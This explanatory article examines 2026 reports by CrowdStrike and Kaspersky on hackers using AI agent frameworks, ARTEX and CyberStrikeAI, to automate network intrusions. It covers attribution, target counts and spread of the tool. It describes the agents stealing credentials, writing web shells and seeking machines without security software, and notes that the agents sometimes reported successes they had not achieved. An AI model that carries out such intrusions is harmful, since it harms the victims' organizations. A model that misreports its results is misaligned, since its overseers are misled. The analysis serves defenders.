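# AI-agent cyberattacks by Chinese-linked hackers: the CrowdStrike and Kaspersky reports on ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

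## What the two companies reported, and the background needed to read it

In the autumn of 2026 two security companies separately reported that hackers had handed much of the work of breaking into computer networks to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. The American company CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) on October 29. The report covers Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China, and ARTEX, software for running AI agents. According to CrowdStrike, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days.

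The Russian company Kaspersky followed on November 2 with a report on attackers who had used a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Kaspersky did not tie these attackers to any known group and found only signs that they spoke Chinese.

Zorz (2026) writes in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that the two campaigns don't appear to be connected. In both, a human picks the targets and sets the goals, and a language model works out the commands. The campaigns are also easy to confuse because the reports were covered at around the same time. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) appeared on October 30, but most coverage of CrowdStrike's report dates from November. The security news site BleepingComputer covered it on November 2, the day Kaspersky published,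 and Zorz covered both reports in one article a day later. Afriquinfos' *Des cyberattaques pilotées par l'IA contre des établissements d'enseignement* (2026) came out on December 5, but it concerns the same attacks Kaspersky observed in September and October, not a new wave.

Nearly everything public about either campaign comes from the company that reported it. Bot Mutiny pointed out in *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) that neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's article cites confirmation from a government or a victim. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and the Afriquinfos article credits a Kaspersky product with detecting the campaign Kaspersky reported. None of this is a reason to disbelieve them. CrowdStrike's evidence is unusually direct because it recovered transcripts of the agents at work from the attackers'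 own server, which intermittently left files open to view. Investigators more often have to guess at AI use from the speed or style of an attack.

Kaspersky's report was not the first public account of a real attack automated with AI. The AI company Anthropic had published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) almost a year before, about activity that it detected in September 2025. The Russian news site CNews nevertheless carried Kaspersky's announcement under the headline *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026), which presents the report as the first detailed technical analysis of such an attack.

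### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts usually divide a break-in into stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the attackers learn which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The next stage is entry, for example through a stolen password, an unfixed software flaw, or a malicious document that an employee opens.

An intruder who has just broken into a network often controls only one unimportant machine. Post-exploitation is everything the intruder does from there, such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and copying data. At this stage attackers often install an implant, a program on the victim's machine that carries out commands sent from the attackers' server. Post-exploitation also includes lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in the same network. The goal of lateral movement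 is often to gain a domain administrator account, which gives control over nearly all of an organization's Windows machines and users. In espionage cases, the last stage is stealing data such as mailboxes, documents and databases.

Real intrusions are less orderly than this. Attackers do reconnaissance again once inside, because the network looks different from there, and they may stop for weeks between stages. An "AI attack" may also use AI for only part of the attack. In one incident Kaspersky reconstructed, the attackers broke in and first explored the network by hand, paused for two weeks, and only then installed the implant that connected the network to their AI agent.

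### What an agent adds

For a harmless example of the loop inside an agent, suppose a laptop's owner asks one to free up space on a full disk. The model first issues a command to list the size of every folder. The output comes back as text and shows that a folder of videos fills half the disk. The model then issues a command to list that folder's contents, which include two files with different names and exactly the same size. Files of equal size are not always copies, so its next command compares them byte by byte. They match, so the model deletes one, checks the free space, finds that there is now enough, and stops.

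Nobody wrote those steps beforehand. An ordinary script could also have searched for duplicate files, but only if its programmer had thought of duplicates, and on a laptop whose disk was full of old backups it would have found nothing and quit. The agent would have found the backups in the first listing and continued from there. Unlike a script, though, it can also misread a result and base its next several steps on the mistake.

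An attack uses the same loop with different commands. The operator, the human who chooses the targets and directs the agents, sets a goal. The model selects a tool and writes a command. The implant runs the command on the victim's machine and sends back the result, which the model uses to decide what to try next. Afriquinfos reports that in the Kaspersky case, the AI ran entirely on the attackers' side and the implant behaved like a conventional remote-control program.

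To do this, a language model needs an agent framework, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and divides up the work. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are agent frameworks, and the server on which the attackers run one is called the controller. ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, and Vapor Panda connected it mostly to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Zorz reports that in the transcripts CrowdStrike recovered, a human operator stepped in at decision points with written instructions in Chinese.

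### Why attackers can use testers' tools

Both frameworks began as software for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Banks and governments pay for such tests because a tester who has actually reached the payroll database is much more persuasive than a list of possible flaws. A testing tool therefore has to be able to break in to be useful, and it works the same way when the owner hasn't consented and the attack is a crime.

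ARTEX's author took the usual position that the software was for learning, research and authorized testing, and that unlawful use went against its purpose. YAC News quotes the author's statement in *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). There is no reason to doubt that ARTEX had legitimate uses. It won a simulated-attack contest that the Chinese technology company Baidu ran that September, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026).

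Supporters of publishing such tools argue that it lets defenders, including those who can't afford professional testers, find their own vulnerabilities before attackers do. The opposing argument is that attackers get the same tool at the same price and can use it immediately, while defenders still have to arrange a test, read the findings and fix the problems. The dates support the second argument, at least for the first months. The author released ARTEX on July 26, and the FBI says malicious use began no later than August, so defenders had at most about five weeks to use it before attackers did.

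### How companies decide who did it

ARTEX comes from a Chinese developer, but anyone could download it, so its use is poor evidence of who is behind an attack. In early October, CrowdStrike described the use of ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and called the attacker unknown in the report's title, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

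Attribution, or deciding who is behind an attack, depends on combining clues that are each weak. Investigators look at malware that has appeared before, the internet addresses the attackers used, and the attackers' language, working hours and choice of victims. *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (Greig, 2026) describes a fairly typical case. The security company Bitdefender tied a spying campaign to China because at least one of its malware strains had links to another China-based group and several of its internet addresses belonged to Chinese telecommunications companies. Kaspersky's clues about the attacks on educational institutions were comments in Chinese in the attackers' scripts, the use of a Chinese online service, and server restarts that fell mostly in business hours.

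All of these clues can mislead. A hacker may use a script containing someone else's comments, and one who wants to look Chinese can rent a server in China. Shared malware may come from a single group or from several groups with the same supplier. The security company Check Point found related malware in three espionage operations. It linked the operations but still treated them as three clusters of activity, as reported in The Hacker News' *Three China-Nexus Espionage Campaigns Linked Through Sparrow Malware Ecosystem* (2026).

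The same hackers seem to have so many names because each security company sees only the attacks that reach its own customers and sensors, groups together those that look alike, and names the result. A company with other customers groups attacks differently, and if it adopted a rival's name, it would be vouching for evidence it has never seen. CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named adversaries. The second word of each name gives the affiliation, so in CrowdStrike (2026) the Pandas are tied to China and Famous Chollima to North Korea. Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike used to call VexatiousTemper, overlaps with a group that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. This means that some of the same activity appears in both companies' files, but the two names don't necessarily stand for the same people.

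The labels for a group's relation to a state need the same care, because they differ a good deal in strength:

- "Chinese-speaking" is the weakest. It describes the operators' language, and it would fit a criminal in Singapore as well as an officer in Beijing. From Kaspersky it doesn't exclude a state either, since the company habitually sorts attackers by language. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q4 2025* (2026) files Sandworm, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, under "Russian-speaking activity".
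- "China-nexus", CrowdStrike's term, is stronger. It covers groups that the company judges to be tied to China or to serve its interests. The argument often runs through the choice of victims: TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike Identifies New China-Nexus Espionage Actor* describes a group called Warp Panda whose operations fit Beijing's long-term intelligence priorities. A contractor selling to the government could earn the label, and so could a government unit.
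- "State-sponsored" asserts that a government pays for, directs or knowingly backs the work. To support it, somebody needs evidence about people and institutions as well as about computers. Prosecutors sometimes claim to have it. CyberScoop recalls that the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals over an espionage campaign, among them two alleged members of a group that Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon.

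News reports tend to attribute attacks more firmly than their sources do. The Hacker News opened its article on Vapor Panda with "Chinese state-sponsored threat actors", but it quoted CrowdStrike as saying "targeted intrusion adversary", a term that doesn't specify a sponsor. CrowdStrike may well believe the group has one. But nobody has publicly shown a chain of command from the Chinese government to the ARTEX controller, and nobody has publicly alleged one for the attacks on educational institutions.

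### Targeted and compromised

The figure of 200 is also easy to misread. It counts organizations that the attackers targeted, whether or not they got in, while a confirmed compromise requires evidence that they did. Many headlines blurred this distinction. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that of the more than 200 organizations, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine, and saw password guessing and scans for credentials in at least twelve others.

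The gap between targets and successful intrusions matters more when agents carry out the attacks, because trying another target takes little extra effort. A count of targets mostly measures how many names the attackers listed and how long they ran the software. Anthropic's 2025 case had a similar gap on a smaller scale, with about 30 targets and only a few successful intrusions.

Nine is a minimum, so dividing it by 200 would not give a reliable success rate. CrowdStrike published within a day or two of the end of the 11 days it describes, when some victims may not yet have known they had been compromised. It also placed a third Latin American foreign ministry between the nine and the 200, as "likely" compromised. Vaguer verbs call for similar caution. CrowdStrike has written elsewhere that one group's password guessing "impacted" more than 340 American organizations, which doesn't establish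 how many of them lost anything.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

The dates of ARTEX's release, first misuse and withdrawal, and of the November warnings, come from YAC News. IntelFusions is the source for the contest, the first South Korean attacks and the October reports on software companies.

- July 26: A Chinese developer publishes ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- August: Malicious use of ARTEX begins by this month at the latest, by the FBI's dating.
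- September: ARTEX wins Baidu's contest.
- September–October: Kaspersky observes the CyberStrikeAI attacks on educational institutions.
- Late September: Traces of ARTEX turn up in attacks on South Korean banks.
- October 7: CrowdStrike reports on the South Korean attacks without naming a culprit.
- October 8: ARTEX's developer announces its withdrawal; existing copies remain in circulation.
- October 17: Vapor Panda's campaign with ARTEX begins.
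- By October 22: Microsoft and the security company Wiz report attacks on software companies involving an AI agent.
- October 29: CrowdStrike publishes its report on Vapor Panda.
- November 2: Kaspersky publishes its report on CyberStrikeAI.
- November 6: The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns of a copy of ARTEX with a hidden backdoor.
- November 13: The FBI issues an alert on ARTEX.
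- December 5: Kaspersky's findings appear in French on Afriquinfos.

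## ARTEX: how it works and how it spread

Users install ARTEX on their own server and control it through a web page called the console, where they state a goal in ordinary language. The FBI described ARTEX in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of November 13 that draws heavily on security companies' reports. The alert uses the odd term "super intelligence (SI) agents" for ordinary AI agents. The "SI" models it lists are well-known language models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

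### One goal, many agents

CrowdStrike could see how ARTEX divides up a job because it had the transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller. A main agent hands parts of the goal to planner agents and worker agents. As the names suggest, the planners work out what to try and the workers try it. Cornelißen writes that all the agents record their findings in one shared graph.

Dividing the work this way lets several agents run at the same time. An agent with one task and a short set of notes also does better than one that has to carry the whole history, because a language model can take in only so much text at once and tends to get less reliable as irrelevant material piles up. No single agent has seen everything, but the graph makes up for that.

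A graph in this sense is a collection of facts joined by links. Suppose a moving company used such a system to plan how to get a piano into a third-floor apartment. One worker finds the staircase too narrow, but records that the living room has a large window over the courtyard. Another worker, checking where a truck could park, has already recorded that the courtyard gate is wide enough for one. Neither fact is a plan by itself, but a planner that can read both sees that the window and the gate open onto the same courtyard, gives up on the staircase, and sends a worker to find out what a crane costs.

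Without the shared record, the first worker would have reported only that the piano doesn't fit, and the planner might have sent another worker to measure the same staircase. Zorz reports that the agents in Vapor Panda's attacks similarly moved on to another route when one failed.

Shared memory can spread mistakes too. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) summarizes research by the security company Check Point, which found ARTEX's agents running large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars. The agents also failed at some tasks and "hallucinated" successes, meaning they reported results they hadn't achieved. If a worker enters such a result in the graph, every planner that reads it may build on it.

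CrowdStrike reported that the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, in a single intrusion. That is roughly a billion words, or ten thousand novels. The total is probably so high largely because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the framework has to resend the relevant notes for every decision. Much of the text was presumably the same material repeated.

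How much a person has to do is less clear. The FBI, describing what the software allows, says ARTEX requires "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". CrowdStrike described how one experienced group, Vapor Panda, used it, and there the operator also gave the agents instructions along the way. The operator may have stepped in because the agents were stuck, or only because giving a hint was quicker.

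### The models behind the agents

The FBI lists the outside models that users can connect to ARTEX. They include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, and a group it describes as open-source or Chinese: DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Grok, although Grok is American. Users can also combine models. Vapor Panda supplemented DeepSeek with a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators have analyzed, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributes this to the Flash models' balance of capabilities, relatively low cost and weak safeguards against such use. Investigators can only analyze the installations they find, and operators who hide their servers better may prefer other models.

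Cost matters more for these agents than for a chatbot because they read so much. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading the 1.4 billion tokens used just to plan one intrusion costs $140. At $3 per million, it costs $4,200, a difference that would matter to an attacker with 200 targets.

Hackers were using DeepSeek before ARTEX was widely known. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) appeared on August 25, six weeks before CrowdStrike's first report on ARTEX. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) repeats the FBI's remarks about DeepSeek's models but includes no reply from the company.

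Because the models are interchangeable, no single AI company can shut ARTEX down. A company that notices an attacker using its model can close the account, but the attacker can then connect ARTEX to a competitor's model. If a model's files are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, so there is no account to close. ARTEX can also improve whenever the models do, even if nobody changes its code.

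### Release and removal

ARTEX's developer publishes under the name Autumn-27. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, and Greig and YAC News both take the name from the Journal. Autumn-27 was already an established author of security software. According to YAC News, the account also publishes a code library that ARTEX builds on and a scanning platform with more than 2,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. ARTEX's design wasn't entirely new, since its documentation cites Cairn, another Chinese-developed tool, as a reference.

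ARTEX was probably released in July. The FBI gives that month, and Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected systems, gives July 26. Greig gives August, which may come from confusion with the FBI's statement that criminals and spies were using ARTEX by August.

Censys estimated that ARTEX received 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks, a figure the FBI repeats. That is a lot for a specialist tool, but a star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone ran the software.

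Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that ARTEX's developer denied any connection with the attackers and announced that the tool would become closed source and receive no more updates. The developer's statement is dated October 8, the day after CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean attacks.

YAC News points out that the two announcements conflict. Closing the source suggests that the developer may keep the code for private use, while ending the updates suggests abandoning it. Outsiders can't check which is true, because GitHub shows the same "not found" page for deleted and private projects.

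### Why the removal did not end its use

The developer had released ARTEX under the AGPL, an open-source license that lets anyone copy, change and share the code under the same terms. An author can't revoke that permission for people who already have a copy and follow the terms. "Closed source" could therefore apply only to later versions, and the developer had just said there would be no updates.

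By then many people had copies. Some of these are forks, independent copies of an open-source project that survive when the original disappears. YAC News reports that ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security company, examined 184 ready-to-run samples of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families of forks. All had the same core, and some had new names.

An English translation of ARTEX appeared the same day the developer's original came down, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The translation made ARTEX much easier to use for people who don't read Chinese. On November 20, users were forking it about once every two minutes, and by November 24 they had made more than 6,900 forks of the translation alone.

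The FBI also mentions archived copies and a paid edition. Google's security researchers mention the paid edition too, but neither they nor the FBI name its seller. The paid edition could help ARTEX last, because its seller has a financial reason to keep it working after the volunteers lose interest.

Cox, who writes for the news site 404 Media, spoke to multiple people who were distributing the code for anyone to download. The quotation in the article's title, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere", is a fair description, but it also gives anyone who redistributes ARTEX a convenient argument that one more copy does no harm. That argument has some force for a person who only keeps an old copy online. It is weaker for those who translate the program, maintain it or package it for easy installation, because they bring in users who couldn't have managed with the original.

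According to a Cloud Security Alliance research note that YAC News describes, a prebuilt version of ARTEX contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Users had downloaded this version about 9,000 times. Probably far fewer people ran it, since one person can download a package repeatedly, and only 62 installations visible from the internet were running the tampered version between November 2 and 4.

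The Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. But security researchers who installed that copy to study ARTEX would have exposed their own machines to whoever planted the backdoor. If attackers installed the copy, any stolen data they kept on the same machine could potentially have been exposed too.

### Counting the consoles

Estimates of how far ARTEX has spread rely on counting its consoles. Some operators leave the console page exposed to anyone on the internet, so companies that scan the internet can recognize and count these pages.

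The FBI reported "over 1,600" exposed consoles as of early November. Greig traces this figure to Censys, but Censys's *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026), published on November 5, gives 1,465. The reason for the gap isn't clear, though the FBI may have had a later count. Poireault reports that about 650 of the 1,465 machines sit in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which the FBI's summary doesn't mention. Those machines may well belong to very few owners. The other 815 or so installations look distinct.

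The Hacker News reported a much larger number, 8,427, on December 4, citing research published by the security company Intezer. The researchers used data from internet crawls by the company Validin to count every internet address where an exposed ARTEX console appeared between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had removed the original.

Censys counted the consoles online at one time, while Intezer counted all those it saw over half a year, so the two figures don't show growth from 1,465 to 8,427 in less than three weeks. The median console in Intezer's data remained reachable for 8 days, and only 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. Intezer's total also counted a console twice if it moved to another server. The closest comparison is with Intezer's figure for the last week of its data, when about 4,200 consoles were online. This suggests that ARTEX kept spreading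 in November, but a week's total will always exceed a snapshot, and the two companies used different scans.

The Hacker News presents the surge as the opposite of what the removal was supposed to achieve. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the original disappeared. The removal didn't stop the spread, but it is harder to show that it caused the surge. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 appeared after the removal and 831 before it. August contributed a few dozen at most, so nearly 800 must have appeared between the start of September and October 8, or around 150 a week. ARTEX was therefore already spreading fast while the original was still available. The removal also came one day after CrowdStrike's report, and the publicity could have attracted new users even without the removal.

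Some of those new users were defenders, and many of the consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, which carry out penetration tests. News of the attacks gave both groups a good reason to install ARTEX to study it, so part of the surge may reflect people preparing for attacks. These users can't be told apart from criminals and spies in either count.

Censys also checked the same 1,465 machines for other suspicious activity. It found that 155 of them, or 10.6%, ran at least one other program that it classifies as a threat, and 32 had publicly accessible folders containing tools for various stages of an attack. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove a crime, because Censys's list of threats includes the scanning platform by ARTEX's own developer, and red teams use many of the same programs as criminals. CyberStrikeAI, the framework in the Kaspersky case, appeared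 on 70 of the machines. Silas Cutler, who wrote the Censys report, took the overlap as a sign that operators use several agent frameworks "side by side".

The language of a console is also a poor guide to who runs it. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. The language depends on which version the operator installed, and an English speaker may well have installed the Chinese one in the weeks before a translation existed.

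The counts also miss attackers. Scans don't detect consoles behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably significantly higher. Careful attackers have the most reason to hide theirs. The number of consoles also doesn't indicate the number of victims, since one installation can be used for many attacks. Vapor Panda used a single controller to target more than 200 organizations.

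## Vapor Panda's espionage campaign with ARTEX

Vapor Panda has been active since at least February 2021. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of CrowdStrike's account, before this campaign the group mostly targeted governments, think tanks, energy companies and companies that extract raw materials, and CrowdStrike had never seen it use AI tools. The group started using ARTEX on October 17, 2026.

CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda's mission as "access development", which roughly means breaking into networks and keeping a way back in so that spying can follow. In a passage that The Hacker News quotes, CrowdStrike argues that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand, while the mission stayed mostly the same. The title of CrowdStrike's report, which includes the phrase "Grow Global Espionage Campaign", also describes the expansion of an existing activity.

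Vapor Panda's targets became more varied and now include chipmakers, drug companies, banks and nuclear firms, but some of that variety may only reflect CrowdStrike's better view of the group's activity. In earlier years, CrowdStrike probably identified targets mostly by finding the group's traces in victims' networks, which would miss many of the organizations it tried and failed to enter. In October, CrowdStrike could also read the attackers' own files on their targets. Including the failed attempts would make the list of targets look broader even if the group's interests hadn't changed.

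### What the controller exposed

CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team, OverWatch, noticed attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller. Bot Mutiny reports that the controller intermittently exposed the agents' transcripts, the attackers' tools and their target files. An experienced espionage group is unlikely to have exposed these on purpose, so presumably somebody set the server up carelessly.

The transcripts are the most valuable material because they contain both the operator's written instructions and the agents' steps. This let CrowdStrike tell which decisions a person had made, at least in the portions it recovered.

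This material was exposed only intermittently, so it may be incomplete, and Vapor Panda may have run other controllers that nobody found. The notes ARTEX's agents keep are also weak proof of success, because the agents sometimes report results they haven't achieved. Confirming that an agent stole a password requires evidence from the victim's network.

The 11 days are also only the period that CrowdStrike wrote about. The CyberScoop article *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) described the campaign as still active on October 30.

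### Nine, 140 or more than 200

CrowdStrike's written figures fall into groups with very different evidence behind them:

| What CrowdStrike reported | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Confirmed activity after a successful break-in | 9 |
| Password guessing or scans for credentials | at least 12 others |
| All targets | more than 200, in at least 14 countries |

The nine organizations make up slightly under 4.5% of the more than 200 targets. Adding the other 12 brings the share to only about a tenth. The table does not show the outcome for the remaining organizations, roughly 180 in all.

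Nine is only a minimum, so 4.5% isn't a success rate, and the true figure is quite likely higher. The transcripts show that at a pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines that didn't run Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software. Cornelißen adds that the agents were then supposed to focus on those machines. If they did the same elsewhere, much of the activity took place where CrowdStrike has the least visibility.

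The day after the report, Kapko published a much larger number from CrowdStrike, which said that about 70% of the targets either were confirmed compromises or showed evidence of a successful intrusion that gave it "moderate confidence". That is around 140 organizations, and Kapko's headline omits the qualification and says that the group compromised 140 targets. In intelligence writing, moderate confidence usually means that the information is credible but too thin or too poorly corroborated to support a firmer judgment.

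The nine and the 140 can both be right if they measure different things. The nine are organizations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders acted after getting in. The 140 may include many where the agents got in and did little else. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told Kapko how cheaply ARTEX could run a "mass-exploitation campaign" and leave behind a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker send commands to a web server. Such a campaign would produce many shallow break-ins, but this explanation of the figures is a guess. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, a commentary published more than a month after the report, still listed the nine, the 12 and the 70% together without reconciling them.

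The higher figure warrants some caution. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft investigated a separate ARTEX campaign, which it attributes to a group it calls Storm-0940, and concluded that most of the targeting had failed. Vapor Panda may have been more skilled or had better material to start from, or the two companies may have set different thresholds for success. On the evidence so far, only nine organizations are confirmed victims, and 140 is CrowdStrike's estimate of how many more there might be.

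### Who the targets were

The most serious intrusions CrowdStrike described were at government ministries. According to Bot Mutiny, the group conducted "extensive intrusions" at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably compromised a third. It also compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike did not name the countries. Foreign ministries are standard targets for espionage because their mail contains negotiating positions and reports from embassies. Interior ministries typically oversee the police.

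In one European country, which CrowdStrike also left unnamed, the group targeted most of the central government at once. The Hacker News lists the targets as the foreign ministry, the presidency, the prime minister's office, and the bodies responsible for defense, justice, finance and intelligence. The list doesn't establish that the attackers got into any of them. Cornelißen, writing for German readers, notes that Germany, Austria and Switzerland don't appear in CrowdStrike's report.

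The group aimed a single engagement, meaning one job set up in ARTEX, at 19 American organizations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defense, nuclear and financial sectors. That figure counts targets and doesn't show how many were breached. A human team would have little reason to combine a drug company and a nuclear firm in one job, because almost nothing it learned about the first would help against the second. A long and mixed list is much less of a problem for ARTEX, which can assign different agents to each company.

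The remaining targets included telecommunications providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. Telecom providers can be valuable to spies because they carry other people's communications. CrowdStrike saw password guessing or scans for credentials at 12 or more organizations, including American think tanks and European government bodies. Zorz calls the guessing password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords against many accounts.

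The group installed an implant called BloodAlchemy at the nine confirmed victims. The Hacker News reports that more password guessing, network scanning and reconnaissance followed. Such activity is typical after a break-in and fits CrowdStrike's view that the group was collecting ways into networks. Much less is public about what the group stole.

### What the operator did and what the agents did

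The operator's messages are labeled "human instruction" in the transcripts. In them, according to Bot Mutiny, the operator directed the agents to write web shells and extract domain administrators' passwords. The operator also wanted to know which machines had security software installed.

These are goals, similar to those an experienced hacker might give a junior colleague. CrowdStrike calls the campaign an escalation "from single intrusions to multiple simultaneous engagements directed by a human operator". A person who has to type every command can work seriously on only one or two networks at a time, but someone who steps in only at decision points can monitor many more.

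The intrusion at a Greek government body shows most clearly who contributed what. CrowdStrike's description of it, which Zorz quotes in full, can be told in stages:

- Before entry, the operator gave the agent a file copied from the organization's mail server in 2022. The file contained authentication keys, which are secrets that a computer system uses to check who is allowed in. The organization had probably not changed them since.
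- The agent used the keys to pass itself off as an administrator of the mail system, and then read people's mailboxes.
- In one user's sent mail, there were settings for the organization's VPN, the protected connection that employees use to reach the internal network from outside. The settings alone were not enough.
- The operator had the missing piece, a key for the VPN, and described it as coming from an email leak in May 2024.
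- With the settings and the key together, the agent reached the internal network.

The operator supplied a four-year-old file and a two-year-old key. No language model could have worked these out by reasoning, and this route would have been closed without them. The agent turned the old keys into access to current mail, then combined what the mail contained with the operator's second contribution. It is less clear how much the operator explained about using the material. CrowdStrike writes that the operator "supplied" the keys and the agent "used" them, which could mean that the agent figured out their purpose or that it received detailed directions.

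It's also unclear how Vapor Panda got the old material. The group may have stolen the 2022 file itself, which would mean it had been inside the Greek mail server years before, or it may have got the file from someone else. The account of where the VPN key came from is the operator's own, and CrowdStrike repeated it without vouching for it.

The case suggests one practical use for agents, the routine work of checking whether old stolen keys still work. A group that has spied for years probably has a great deal of stolen data, most of it out of date. Checking old keys is tedious, and a skilled person's time is usually better spent elsewhere. If an agent can do it for a few dollars, it becomes worth going through all the data. One case isn't enough to establish that Vapor Panda was doing this systematically.

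The agents seem to have found more of the attack route themselves at two pharmaceutical companies. At one, they started from weaknesses in an internet-facing system and moved into the company's cloud account, which let them run commands on thousands of machines. They finally obtained an administrator account for the whole enterprise. At the other, according to Cornelißen, they gained full control of part of the company's working systems through a service that didn't require a login.

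Zorz describes the techniques in all these cases as familiar. The agents stood out for the number of routes they tried, working on websites, cloud accounts, mail, VPN connections and internal Windows systems in parallel. A human team can do the same but needs a specialist for most of these.

### 1.4 billion tokens and 1,500 commands an hour

One of CrowdStrike's two measures of the agents' activity is the 1.4 billion tokens that the planning agents read in a single intrusion. Even if that intrusion lasted all 11 days, they read an average of about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, per second. A person reads about four words per second. Much of the text was presumably repeated, so the figure is better evidence of how much computing the attackers used than of how much new information the agents took in.

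The Hacker News quotes CrowdStrike as inferring "far higher consumption across the operation as a whole". That must be right, because the 1.4 billion figure excludes the worker agents and every other intrusion. But multiplying it by 200 would be a mistake, since an attack that fails early uses very little, and CrowdStrike may have picked this intrusion as an example because its total was so high.

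The other measure is speed. Meyers told Kapko that with ARTEX "we could see it exceed 1,500 commands an hour". Over 15 years of tracking intruders who typed their commands by hand, CrowdStrike typically saw up to 40 an hour. The claim that the agents were 37 times as fast as a human comes from dividing 1,500 by 40, which gives 37.5. It appears in *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), an article in the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews that draws on Kapko's.

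Kapko also writes that requests came "as often as every 10 seconds", which is 360 an hour, but bangkokbiznews wrongly equates this with 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds. Both figures could be correct if, for example, each agent sent a request every 10 seconds and four or five agents were working at once. A single agent would then be about nine times as fast as a busy human intruder, and the rest of the 37-fold difference would come from having several agents.

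It is also unclear whether the figure of 1,500 commands an hour covers one victim or everything the controller did. Right after giving it, Meyers talked about what would happen "if you diversify that across 200 targets". If the commands were spread evenly over 200 organizations, each would receive one every eight minutes, which is slower than a person works. If the figure describes a single victim, the agents were much faster than any human intruder CrowdStrike normally sees.

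Even on that reading, a command is a poor unit for comparing people with agents. A person might scan a thousand machines with one command, while an agent might check them one at a time and send a thousand. Agents also repeat themselves. Microsoft has observed that ARTEX "retries variations on the same technique" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*), and every retry counts as a command whether or not it achieves anything. The baseline of 40 an hour is also a problem, because it is a round number from an interview and was the top of the typical range, while 1,500 seems to be a peak.

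The comparison supports the claim that the agents could issue commands faster than any person could type. A security team used to having hours between an intruder's steps may have much less time to react. But it doesn't follow that an intrusion finishes 37 times sooner, or that a group with ARTEX breaks into 37 times as many networks.

### The attribution to China

CrowdStrike concludes that the operator spoke Chinese, that the operator belonged to Vapor Panda, and that Vapor Panda works for China. Each claim needs different evidence.

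The evidence that the operator spoke Chinese is good. The operator wrote instructions in Chinese during the attack, on a server whose contents were presumably meant to stay private, so they are better evidence than Chinese comments in a script would be. The instructions' timestamps were in China Standard Time, but anyone can set a server to that time zone, and Singapore and Manila share the same hour. Trent adds that the operator used mainland Chinese testers' slang for CrowdStrike's Falcon software, but this clue is weaker than it sounds because the slang is also the ordinary Chinese word for a falcon.

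The link to Vapor Panda in particular is harder for outsiders to judge. One published clue is the BloodAlchemy malware, which The Hacker News describes as a derivative of ShadowPad. Several Chinese espionage groups have used ShadowPad, so malware from that family is stronger evidence of a link to China than of a link to any one group. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and can compare the new activity with its own records. Readers of its report can't, so they mostly have to rely on CrowdStrike's judgment on this point.

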